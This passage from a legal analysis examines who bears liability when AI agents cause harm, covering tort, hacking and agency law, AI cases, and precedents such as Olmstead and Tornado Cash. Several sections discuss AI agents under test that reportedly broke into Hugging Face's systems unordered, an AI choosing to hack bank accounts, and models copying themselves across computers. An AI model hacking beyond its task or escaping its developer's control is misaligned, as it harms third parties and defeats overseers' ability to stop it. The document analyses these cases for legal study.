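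Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities has a similar origin. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner's reservoir burst into old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had hired competent contractors and had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. American courts have developed the idea into a rule for activities such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

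Ordinary use of AI agents is too common for this rule to apply, but testing models with strong hacking skills and no safeguards is uncommon enough that it could. Nearly everyone also calls what happened an "escape." But stolen data and a few days of repairs are not physical harm, though a break-in that shut down a hospital's equipment might cause it.

California's own allegations also pose a problem for strict liability. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability after a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. He reasoned that careful handling would have prevented the leak, so ordinary negligence law was adequate. If Bonta proves that better isolation and monitoring would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, he also gives OpenAI an argument that testing such models is not abnormally dangerous. Strict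 liability would make more sense if the experts testified that no known precautions could reliably contain the models.

Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, thinks the state of the science supports that second view. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that courts should treat training and deploying some advanced systems as abnormally dangerous. Because no court could collect damages after the worst accidents, Weil would also let juries award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The break-in might qualify, which would partly address the problem of losses that nobody will insure.

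### Hacking without a hacker

Hacking is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity. In one respect, the Act fits the break-in better than it fitted Comet. Comet contacted Amazon from the customer's computer, whereas OpenAI itself was running the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, with no customer in between.

However, the statute requires intent for its main offences, including the access offence in Amazon's suit and the offence of sending code or commands to damage a computer. No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems or knew about the attack while it was going on. The AI agents may have planned it in detail, but under Judge Smith's reading of "whoever", only people and companies can commit the offence. A company's criminal intent normally comes from a human employee, so a court would have to look, as in *Quoine*,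 to the engineers, who knew that something like this might happen but did not choose it.

A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI was willfully blind. The Supreme Court has said that willful blindness can count as knowledge if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately took steps to avoid confirming it. Missing the warning signs through poor monitoring would not be enough. The statute is also of little use to Hugging Face in a civil suit, because Congress expressly excluded claims for negligent software design.

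Weakening the intent requirement would make prosecution easier, but it would also create legal risk for good-faith security researchers and for users whose AI agents act outside their instructions. Criminal law seems better reserved for developers who direct a system at a victim or knowingly let an attack continue.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, rules out one defence that OpenAI might want to raise. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

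The statute creates no new claim. Hugging Face would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong, and a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable laboratory would have foreseen an attack of this kind, but not that it isn't liable because the AI did it. Those two arguments rely on much of the same evidence, and judges will have to distinguish between them. The result may be close to the English taskforce's position. It is also unclear how the statute applies to Bonta's own suit, in which the plaintiff is the people of California and much of the alleged harm is a risk.

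The statute helps the brother in the kettle example only modestly. Neither the deployer nor his sister could argue in defense that the assistant had decided on its own to publish his address, because the statute covers users as well as deployers. He would still have to show that one of them had been careless. If courts adopted the comparison with employees, he could hold the deployer liable without showing that it had been careless, because the assistant published the address while carrying out the purchase, and doing so was at most a detour from its task.

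Congress could settle the matter nationally. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would define AI systems as products, relying on product law rather than employment law. Barmann reports that when California sued, Congress also had before it a comprehensive AI bill that both OpenAI and Anthropic support, but had not passed it.

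## What the cases share, where they differ, and which precedents are likely to govern

None of the eight main disputes has produced an appeal ruling on who pays when an AI agent injures someone. A lawyer with such a case has to argue from rulings on related questions, and several of those rulings bind only the parties.

| Case | Legal question | Comparison chosen | Person held responsible | Stage | Weight as precedent |
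|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quoine v B2C2* | Does a mistake about price undo a contract between two programs? | A machine that carries out its programmer's plan | Quoine, for cancelling valid trades | Final appeal after a trial | Binding in Singapore, persuasive elsewhere |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Who answers for a chatbot's wrong statement? | A page of the company's website | Air Canada | Final small-claims decision | Binds only the parties |
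| *Mobley v. Workday* | Is a software vendor an employer's "agent" under discrimination statutes? | An outside company doing delegated hiring work | Nobody yet; possibly Workday | Past the motion to dismiss, no trial | Persuasive |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Is a chatbot app a product? | A product in its design, though not in its ideas | Nobody; reports of a settlement | Motion to dismiss | Persuasive |
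| *United States v. Heppner* | Are a client's exchanges with Claude secret? | An outsider the client confided in | No liability in issue; Heppner lost the secrecy | Ruling before trial | Persuasive |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* | Must a litigant reveal her use of ChatGPT? | A tool | No liability in issue; Warner kept her protection | Ruling before trial | Persuasive |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Who "accesses" a shop's computers? | The customer's tool | The customer counts as the visitor; Perplexity probably not liable for hacking | Appeal on a preliminary injunction | Binding on "access" in federal courts in nine western states, on similar facts |
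| *California v. OpenAI* | Was unsafe testing an unfair practice and a public nuisance? | None needed so far | Nobody yet; possibly OpenAI | Complaint | None |

### Two generalisations

No judge in these cases treated software as a legal person. Stephen Thaler's defeats over his inventing machine point the same way.

In most of these disputes, the court must decide which person to attribute the software's acts to, and sometimes the answer is nobody. The Hangzhou court found that the app's promise of 100,000 yuan was not the company's promise or anyone else's. Hugging Face could face the same difficulty if it compared OpenAI's AI agents with employees. Defendants gain the most from this outcome, so they will keep arguing for it.

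A second generalisation is that one system can be a tool under one rule and a product under another. This is logically sound, since a chainsaw is its owner's tool and its maker's product, but none of these courts has yet ruled on the same system under both headings. ChatGPT comes closest. The judge in *Warner* called it a tool, and plaintiffs in San Francisco say it is a defective product, but no judge there has decided that claim. In *Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit left room for both classifications by calling the shopping assistant a tool "for statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026).

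The labels can coexist partly because they describe different aspects of AI. For the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups. "Product" belongs to the group about what AI is, and "agent" to the group about how it works. "Tool", "animal" and "legal entity" describe how people relate to it. The other groups cover what people use AI for, such as replacing workers, and its side effects, such as pollution. Maas thinks an analogy can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose.

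Two analogies clash when they rest on incompatible facts. Maas cites artists who sued the makers of image generators and called the software a collage tool that stores compressed copies of their pictures. Critics replied that it stores no such copies and is more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A court has to find out which description is true before it can choose between the analogies.

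A shop that sues over an AI agent could face a similar problem. If it wins a hacking claim by proving that the developer controlled every step, it will struggle to prove later that the customer controlled those steps and so must pay, because American courts can stop a party from winning one case on a factual claim and then denying that claim in the next.

### What moved the judges

Statutory wording explains much of how these cases were decided. Three of the American judges started from a word or phrase that Congress had chosen: "individual" for an inventor, "any agent" for an employer's helpers, and "whoever" for a hacker. The wording will matter just as much as AI agents become more capable, because software that works alone for a month is still not an individual, and only legislators can change the statutes.

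As assistants take on longer tasks, the user's control will weaken faster than the developer's. The judges in *Perplexity* observed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Suppose a user tells an assistant to keep her kitchen stocked for a year. By the sixth month, a judge would find little direction from her in any particular purchase, but the developer could still retrain, update or switch off the software.

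Running its browser on the customer's own computer helped Perplexity's case. More independent agents could still run there, but people close their laptops, so long tasks will probably run more often on a company's servers. Developers would then lose that advantage.

Judges also asked who could have prevented the harm. Quoine had neglected seven precautions, and the German clinic fixed its chatbot with a simple filter. This factor should count more heavily against companies over time, since a user who isn't watching can prevent little. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects that care that counts as reasonable today may be considered negligent once industry practice settles, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). It also warns that responsibility becomes much harder to assign when several vendors' AI agents work in a chain, because each company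 can blame the next.

The Ninth Circuit's concern about turning ordinary users into conspirators is a reason to protect developers only when the software does what the user asked. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, and someone who asks for a kettle has not agreed to a break-in at a warehouse. A court could hold the developer liable for the break-in without exposing the user to conspiracy liability.

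### Does the word "agent" change the blame?

Experiments suggest that a system's behaviour affects blame more than its label does. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of the label's effect. About 320 people read about a picture made with AI that either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law. Some read that an artist had used the AI as a tool, and others that the AI was itself an artist. The second, "agent" version moved responsibility away from the human artist and towards both the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. The reported statistics imply modest shifts of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. However, the two versions also described the AI as behaving differently, so the label may not explain the whole effect.

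*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wording alone changes whom people hold responsible for harm involving AI. Of the 815 participants, 718 read articles about AI that differed in wording but not in substance. One version might say that nobody understands how models "think", and the other that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants then ranked the user, the company and the AI by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. Overall, the evidence favoured little or no effect on any of the three rankings. When articles about language models were analysed separately, the evidence was inconclusive for the user and the AI. The study changed only the wording of the background articles, but a trial lawyer can choose the words that describe the accident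 itself.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports a much larger effect from changing what the AI did. In one of its five studies, about 160 people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money for its user. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47, a gap of almost one standard deviation. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. Proving who chose the means would therefore probably help a lawyer more than finding the right noun for the AI.

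The same researchers found that adding a careless developer to the story reduced blame on the user but hardly changed blame on the AI. Participants blamed the developer about as much for never running safety tests as for ignoring the results. This finding should worry OpenAI if a jury ever hears about the Hugging Face break-in. Blaming the AI also doesn't necessarily reduce blame on its developer. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who stressed the AI's own role tended to blame its developer more.

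The law does not let jurors assign fault to software, so a juror who blames the software must assign that fault to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault in stories about incidents such as a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told all the jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

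Three participants each initially gave the victim 10 per cent of the blame for the leaked manuscript, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. One then moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, and another raised the other three shares in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, but cut the deployer's to 30. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 73 per cent moved at least part of its share to the victim or user. Under a stricter measure, which allows for proportional increases, 27 per cent did.

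Victims lose money this way, since many states reduce damages by the victim's share of fault and a few award nothing to a victim who bears any fault. Treating AI agents like employees would prevent this, because an employer takes on the employee's entire share. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 per cent put the employer over the threshold for paying all the damages.

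None of these experiments tested whether the words "tool" and "agent" change how judges rule. The nearest evidence comes from *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which compared a machine with a human. In one part, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking pedestrian after glare misled either its driver or its sensors. On average, they gave the self-driving taxi 52 per cent of the fault and the human-driven taxi 43, a gap of just over a third of a standard deviation. In the other, 436 judges set damages for a similar accident and awarded more when no human had been driving. So judges, like the public, seem to be harsher on machines. A Korean experiment that finished in March 2026 should show whether legal vocabulary matters. Its 6,200 lay participants judged accidents involving human-driven and self-driving cars, some in legal terms and others in everyday language, according to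 the AEA RCT Registry's *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2025).

### Five forecasts

These forecasts concern American courts over the next five years or so. The percentages are rough judgments, not calculations.

The contract for **a mistaken purchase** will probably stand if the order looked ordinary to the shop (85 per cent). Courts will apply the electronic transactions statutes and the usual rules on mistake. Lawyers will cite *Quoine*, but a test based on the programmer's intentions doesn't suit software whose choices nobody wrote. The customer's chance of recovering the price from the deployer is about even, because no court has decided whether a shopping assistant's deployer is the customer's legal agent. The contract would be less likely to stand if AI agents began sending shops their users' instructions with the orders. A shop that received the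 instruction "electric kettle" with an order for a stovetop one would have reason to know of the mistake. Whether the contract stands would matter much less if customers had a statutory right to return what an AI agent bought.

When an AI agent breaches a site's terms, contract law will probably matter more than hacking law (80 per cent), because the site can enforce its terms against the customer by closing her account. *Perplexity* will protect the developer from a federal hacking claim if the software runs on the customer's computer and she asked it to use that site. The protection will be weaker, perhaps absent, if the software runs on the developer's servers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) stresses that the judges ruled "on the facts presented", and Amazon is now disputing those facts. The precedent will weaken quickly if Amazon succeeds, and it would also weaken if another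 appeals court ruled the other way.

**A defamatory message.** Suppose the woman's assistant posts a review that falsely accuses the shop of fraud. A court will probably treat the review as hers if she asked for a complaint, and as the deployer's if she didn't (60 per cent). Either way, American defamation law will generally require the shop to prove at least carelessness. *Moffatt* helps little, because it concerned a company's statements to its own customer about its own fares. The Munich ruling against Google has more similar facts but no authority in the United States. A 1996 federal statute protects websites from liability for what other people post. If an appeals court extended that protection to words composed by a company's own software, the deployer would usually escape liability.

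**A discriminatory rejection.** Employers will remain liable for unlawful screening whatever software they use (90 per cent likely). Vendors that take a real part in the screening will also be liable, on the reasoning in *Mobley* (65 per cent likely under federal law, and more likely in California because of its regulation). The Ninth Circuit is the main threat to vendor liability, because it refuses to hold supervisors personally liable and could extend that refusal to outside companies. Evidence that recruiters made the decisions themselves could also defeat the claim against Workday without changing the legal rule. Some legislators are making the vendor's legal category less important. Nguyen and colleagues note that a 2026 Colorado statute divides fault for discriminatory automated decisions between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame.

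If AI agents break into a computer system without anyone ordering it, any liability for the company that ran them will probably rest on its own carelessness or unfair practices (75 per cent). The hacking statute will probably play little part unless an engineer knew about the attack and let it continue. An American appeals court is unlikely to treat AI agents as employees (10 per cent), since it would first have to explain how software can commit a wrong. Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity is only slightly more likely, unless experts show that nobody can reliably contain such systems.

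## How an early classification can fix later oversight

Most rulings on AI agents so far could be out of date within five years, but a few may last much longer and could affect who monitors the software, who keeps records of what it does and who can switch it off. Telephone wiretapping is the clearest American example of an early comparison that lasted. In 1928 the Supreme Court decided that tapping a telephone line was not a search, so for the next 39 years the Constitution did not require police to get a warrant for it.

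### The bootlegger's telephones

During Prohibition, Roy Olmstead ran a business that smuggled liquor from Canada into Seattle. It employed at least fifty people and took in $176,000 in a bad month. Federal agents tapped eight telephones for nearly five months without a warrant, although tapping a telephone was a crime in Washington State. Their typed notes filled 775 pages. They attached their wires in the basement of an office building and in the streets near the smugglers' houses, so they never trespassed on the smugglers' property.

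The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for a 5–4 majority that the agents had only listened, without entering a house or taking anything tangible. He wrote that the telephone wires were no more a part of Olmstead's house than the highways along which they ran.

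The other side compared a telephone call to a sealed letter. In 1878 the Court had written that officials need a warrant to open one in the post, and the telephone companies asked in a brief why a call deserved less protection. Taft answered that a letter is a paper, and that the government carries letters under a legal monopoly but takes no such care of calls. His point about paper at least relies on the Amendment's words, but he did not explain why the monopoly matters when an official learns much the same from reading a letter as from hearing a call. Holmes, dissenting, thought the justices could choose freely because there was "no body of precedents by which we are bound," but the 1928 decision then became a precedent.

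The government's lawyers had warned that Olmstead's argument would lead to extremes. They asked whether police would then break the law by putting a dictaphone in the wall of the office next door. In *Goldman v. United States* (1942), agents pressed a listening device against an office wall, and the Court followed *Olmstead* and allowed it. In *Silverman v. United States* (1961), police pushed a foot-long spike with a microphone through a wall until it touched a heating duct, and the Court found a violation because the spike had physically entered the premises.

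Taft had noted that Congress could protect calls by statute. The Communications Act of 1934 forbade people to intercept a communication and divulge it. In 1937 the Supreme Court held that this covered federal agents, who could no longer use tapped calls as evidence in federal trials. The Act's effect was still more limited than the ban on wiretapping described in Milestone Documents' *Louis D. Brandeis*. The Justice Department decided that its agents could go on tapping as long as nobody disclosed the results outside the government. State courts could still admit tapped calls, and the Act did not cover microphones in walls.

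The U.S. Supreme Court changed course in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Charles Katz had used a public telephone booth in Los Angeles to pass betting information to Miami and Boston, and FBI agents had recorded six of his calls with a device attached to the outside of the booth. Lawyers on both sides argued over whether the booth was a "constitutionally protected area". Justice Potter Stewart's majority opinion declined to classify the booth, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Under that opinion, someone who shuts the door and pays for a call is entitled to assume that nobody is recording it, whether or not the device goes through the wall.

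The government asked the justices to accept the recordings anyway, because the agents had relied on the earlier decisions and had been careful. Stewart agreed that they had shown restraint and that a judge could have authorised what they did. But the agents had set their own limits, and no judge had weighed the evidence beforehand or afterwards reviewed what they had collected. Even scrupulous police had lacked that outside check for 39 years. Six months later, Congress passed a statute that requires a court order for most wiretaps and hidden microphones. It also requires judges and prosecutors to report on these orders, which gives Congress a yearly count.

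In *Katz v. United States*, Stewart wrote that later decisions had already eroded *Olmstead*. Justice Hugo Black dissented, seeing no real departure from *Olmstead* before 1967. He also agreed with Taft that the Amendment's words could not cover an overheard conversation. Trespass has since returned as an additional test, which the Court relied on in 2012 in a case where police had attached a GPS tracker to a car.

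### Why an old ruling survives

Path dependence is the tendency of earlier decisions to narrow later ones, even when nobody would make the earlier ones today. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Oona Hathaway takes three versions of the idea from other fields. In the version from economics, each decision makes a similar one more likely. This happens in law because lower courts must follow precedent and because people invest on the assumption that a ruling will last. In the version from biology, law stays much the same for long periods and then changes quickly, but only by altering existing law. In the version from rational choice theory, the same disputes can produce different rules depending on which reaches court first.

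Baseball shows how much it can matter when a case reaches court and how much an industry invests in reliance on the ruling. In 1922 Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that federal antitrust law did not apply to professional baseball, because games were local events and not interstate commerce. Teams could therefore keep using the reserve clause, which tied a player to his team after his contract expired. When a player challenged the clause in 1953, the justices refused to reconsider, noting that the business had developed for thirty years on the understanding that it was exempt. Over the next four years they held that antitrust law did apply to boxing and football. Football games are no more interstate than baseball games, but baseball's case came first, when judges still defined interstate commerce narrowly.

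The outfielder Curt Flood challenged baseball's antitrust exemption again after his team traded him against his will. In *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972), Justice Harry Blackmun conceded that baseball was interstate commerce and called the exemption "an exception and an anomaly". The Court still kept it, reasoning that Congress had known about it for fifty years and left it alone. In 1998, Congress gave major-league players antitrust protection but left most of the rest of the exemption in place.

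The baseball rule outlasted the wiretap rule for two reasons. Club owners had invested money in reliance on their exemption, while the police had mostly relied on theirs for convenience. Judges are also more willing to overrule their own readings of the Constitution than of a statute, because a legislature can correct a mistake about a statute. So if the Supreme Court adopted the Ninth Circuit's reading of "whoever" in the hacking statute, later justices might keep it even if they disliked it, and tell Amazon to ask Congress. But the law of negligence and defective products comes mostly from judges, who can revise it as Cardozo did in *MacPherson*.

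Bell adds in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that how far a rule can change depends on how many other parts of the law rely on it. By that measure, the ruling that AI systems are not legal persons is probably much harder to change than the ruling on who enters Amazon's computers. Contract, property and criminal law all depend on who counts as a person, while few other rules depend on what "access" means.

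Clayton Gillette's *The Path Dependence of the Law* (2009) argues that precedent can also hide the need for change. If the law clearly treats AI agents as tools, lawyers will stop bringing claims they expect to lose, and judges will then see less evidence of how the software has changed. Hathaway suggests that courts consider relaxing the duty to follow precedent where path dependence is especially harmful. That seems reasonable for fast-moving technology, but it would also make court rulings riskier to rely on.

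### Products built to fit a ruling

Software companies often redesign their products, so they can adapt to a court ruling in a way that baseball clubs hardly could. Aereo, for example, built its internet television service to match the *Cablevision* ruling. It gave each viewer a separate dime-sized antenna, from a bank of thousands, and made a separate copy of each programme for each viewer, though one large antenna would have been the obvious choice for an engineer. Aereo went bankrupt within months of losing in the Supreme Court.

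AI companies now have a similar reason to rearrange their software. Ropes & Gray advises that, because of *Amazon v. Perplexity*, designs in which the user's own device contacts other websites are less likely to raise hacking problems. If most shopping assistants come to work that way, a later court will hesitate to disrupt all of them. But a court can still disregard the technical design, as Aereo found, particularly when no one else has built the same thing.

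### Code that nobody owns

A ruling about cryptocurrency software has already removed a regulator's power. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers. The programs hide where money came from. Many people pay equal amounts into a pool, and each later withdraws the same amount to a different account, so an onlooker cannot match deposits to withdrawals. One user wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, while North Korean hackers used the programs to launder stolen funds. In 2020 the developers held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody, including the developers, could alter or remove at least twenty of the programs.

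The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in 2022, which barred Americans from dealing with it. It relied mainly on a 1977 statute that lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Six users sued. In the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property, because property is something a person can own and nobody could control these programs or keep others from using them.

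The Treasury pointed out that its regulations counted contracts and services "of any nature" as property. Willett replied that everything else on the regulations' list was something people can own, much as Holmes had reasoned in *McBoyle* that the other vehicles all ran on land. Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Treasury Department's Regulatory Overreach on Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* quotes the opinion's description of the programs as "more like a tool" that people use to perform a service. That description left the Treasury with no property to block, while in *Perplexity* the word "tool" accompanied a finding that the customer was the one acting.

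The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2025) reported in a *Van Loon* notice that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March, and then argued that the case no longer needed a ruling. The trial judge disagreed in April, and Protos' *Tornado Cash is safe from US sanctions, says court* reports that the Treasury can no longer put it back on the list.

The loss was smaller than it sounds because the programs had kept running under the sanctions. The North Koreans could still withdraw their money, and the ban mainly stopped people who obey American law. According to Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*, prosecutors keep most of their powers over the people involved, and two of the developers already faced American charges. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many similar projects keep some control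 over their software, so the court's reasoning would probably not apply to them.

The effect on future designs is more worrying. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) explains that Wyoming and Tennessee let organisations run by smart contracts register as legal entities, but only if someone can upgrade the contracts. A developer who complies may come within the Treasury's sanctions power, while one who permanently gives up control stays outside it. This gives developers a reason to give up control, though the article gives no example of one who has done so for that reason.

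An ordinary AI agent is very different from Tornado Cash, because it runs on computers that somebody owns and its developer can usually change it. This may not remain true of every agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Anthropic from October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without a data centre. If a copy spread across computers whose owners did not know it was there, a regulator might still be able to seize the computers but would struggle to name an owner of the software.

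### Who supervises under each category

The category a court chooses can also change who has a reason to supervise an AI agent day to day. The table gives the likely tendencies in American law.

| Classification | Who has most reason to supervise | Likely precautions | Regulator with the clearest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent as a tool | The user, or the business using it | Spending limits, approval steps, watching | Whoever regulates the user's own activity |
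| Supplier as a legal agent | The supplier, and the customer who can instruct it | Records, audits, contracts about who pays | The regulator of the delegated work, such as the EEOC for hiring |
| AI agent like an employee | The company that runs it | Insurance, narrower tasks, quick shutdown | None in particular, since labour regulators protect human workers |
| AI agent as a product | The developer and the sellers | Testing before release, warnings, recalls | Safety agencies, for products they already cover |

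Treating the shopping assistant as a tool gives the main responsibility to its user, who has the least information. She was not watching it and probably keeps no records. The developer could easily keep a log because its servers handled each step, but this category gives it the least reason to. The developer can also stop every copy at once, while the user can only close the app on her own computer. The category works better for a bank or a hospital, which can afford to supervise its software and already has a regulator.

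If the supplier is a legal agent, it owes its customer an account of the money and property it handles, so it has to keep records. Being classified as an agent can also create duties under public law. California's 2025 regulations on hiring software require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, and they treat an employer's agent as an employer. A vendor in Workday's position would therefore have to keep evidence that rejected applicants could later use against it.

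If courts compared AI agents to employees, a company could not avoid liability by showing it had been careful, so records of its safety checks would help it little in court. But it would still save money by preventing accidents, and would have a reason to give AI agents fewer dangerous jobs. Its insurer would probably ask for logs before setting a price. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using AI agents at all if they had no practical way to manage the risk or insure against it. Strict liability is meant to discourage some uses, but a business that cannot get insurance may have to stop using AI agents even where the benefits are large.

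Product law mainly pressures makers to test before release, but it can also give a regulator a direct way to change software. In December 2023, after the federal road safety agency investigated, Tesla recalled about two million cars and altered their Autopilot system through an online update. No American agency has such clear power over an AI shopping assistant. Product law also tends to judge a product as it was when it left the maker, which fits poorly with software that its developer changes every few weeks. The new EU directive addresses this by keeping the maker responsible for as long as the maker controls the software.

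Several of the rulings on AI, including *Ambriz* and the Munich judgment against Google, treat a company's control over its software or data as a reason for liability. A company could respond by giving up control, for example by publishing a model for customers to run themselves. It would then have no logs to hand over, and it could not shut the model down if it proved dangerous. A provider that gave up the ability to read its customers' conversations could not monitor them for misuse.

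Most companies will not give up all control of their models, because their income from subscriptions and updates depends on it. But the incentive to do so is bad, and a court could weaken it by treating the decision to give up control as conduct in its own right. The court would then ask whether a reasonable developer would have released that model without keeping any way to stop it.

Some oversight powers do not depend on how an AI agent is classified. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether the company sells a tool or a product. State attorneys general have similar powers, which California is using against OpenAI. But such suits normally come after something has gone wrong, and they do not replace testing before release.

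### How firmly do early rulings hold?

The AI rulings so far constrain later courts less than *Olmstead* did. Most come from trial judges and don't bind other judges, and the Ninth Circuit set aside the injunction against Perplexity after less than five months. The Ninth Circuit and the trial judge in *Quoine* also tied their rulings to the kind of software before them, so a later judge can depart from them without saying they were wrong.

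Legislators can also override courts, but their record is uneven. Congress took 14 years to add aircraft to the statute in *McBoyle*. It undid two copyright rulings on cable television, the older after eight years and the newer after two. It took six years to pass a partial remedy for wiretaps and 76 to pass one for baseball players. In *Olmstead*, *Flood* and *Van Loon*, the judges pointed out that Congress could change the law. That is true, but it can give everyone a reason not to act. The Court even took Congress's silence as a reason to keep the baseball rule.

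Acting early also has drawbacks. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that new inventions, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation. He says the resulting laws entrench established companies, discourage experiments and replace long-standing legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". This is a serious objection to any statute written around the AI agents of 2026. A large developer can afford to comply with a detailed licensing system and may welcome one that keeps out competitors.

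These examples suggest that how a statute is drafted matters more than when it was written. The Communications Act of 1934 forbade intercepting and divulging messages, but eight years later it offered no protection against a microphone on a wall. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 still covers AI agents fairly well because its drafters described what the software does in general terms. Dickinson's preference for general principles also supports leaving much of this area to negligence law, but it does not prevent a court from adopting a poor comparison first.

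An early ruling seems likely to last when an appeals court bases it on a statute and companies then build their products around it. *Perplexity* is the best candidate among the current cases, if it survives Amazon's new evidence about how Comet works. *Garcia* is a poor candidate because it was a trial judge's ruling on a complaint. Even a short-lived rule can do some permanent damage if it gives nobody a reason to keep records, because a later court can change the law on wiretaps or AI agents but can't recover logs that nobody kept.

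### New categories and duties without a person

Some scholars would rather replace the old categories before judges get used to them. Ning and Ding sort AI systems into three classes and attach a form of oversight to each. A factory robot arm would need strict safety certification. Companies behind companion robots, AI tutors and customer service agents would have duties of care and openness. The most deeply integrated systems would be under continuing supervision. Regulators would reassess a system after a major update or a fixed period, such as twelve months, which is a sensible precaution against an early classification determining later oversight.

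Systems in the middle class would also get "protection against arbitrary deactivation". That could be a mistake, because a deployer might invoke the assistant's protection to resist an order to switch it off. Whether a system belongs to the class also depends partly on how attached people have become to it, so a developer could get the protection by making its software more endearing.

A more promising idea is to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Ning and Ding cite one such proposal, law-following AI, for sufficiently capable systems. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) explains why the software's legal status may matter less than it seems. Suppose a founder asks several AI agents to research a market, design a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors. One may break websites' terms while collecting data, and another may write a fraudulent forecast. Whether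 their behaviour complies with the law doesn't depend on what a court calls them. Kolt notes that California and New York already have statutes that refer to AI models engaging in conduct, such as theft or extortion, that would be a crime if a human had committed it.

Legal duties for AI agents would fill the main gap in the comparison with employees, which is that software cannot commit a wrong. If a statute gave AI agents a duty not to break into computers, an agent that broke in would commit a wrong, and the statute could make the company that ran it pay. The statute would also give developers a reason to build agents that refuse unlawful tasks, which is part of what Kolt calls legal alignment.

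It is less clear which rules such software should follow. It clearly should not break into a computer. The shop's ban on automated buying is a harder case, because a court may decide that the shop's terms are unenforceable. An assistant designed to obey every website's terms would give Amazon much of what it failed to win in the Ninth Circuit. But an assistant that decided for itself which terms to ignore would be making a legal judgment that its user never asked for.

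Kolt also worries that legal doctrine could become "increasingly centralized and brittle" as AI agents take on more legal roles. A developer might train its model on an early decision, and millions of copies would then act on that court's reading of the law every day. Few disputes would reach a judge who could correct it. Developers would at least need to update their models when the law changes and let users see which rule the model had applied.

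Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each AI agent to an identified legal person. Rules written in code would check each action as it happened, and someone could revoke the agent's authority. The registry would work like a car's number plate, which helps an injured person find the owner without settling whether the owner is liable. It would help the brother in the kettle example, who would otherwise have to find out which company ran the software that posted his address. The scheme's main weakness is that it would miss unregistered agents, which are likely to include the most dangerous ones. It also has not been tested empirically, which its designers list among their open questions.

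Judges will keep using comparisons whatever scholars propose. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) distinguishes legal gaps, where no existing rule seems to cover a technology, from overlaps, where more than one does. The shopping assistant is mostly a case of overlap, since agency, contract and product law are all relevant to the kettle. Officials can extend old law, make new law or reassess the whole legal regime, and Crootof and Ard encourage them to choose deliberately and learn from earlier technologies.

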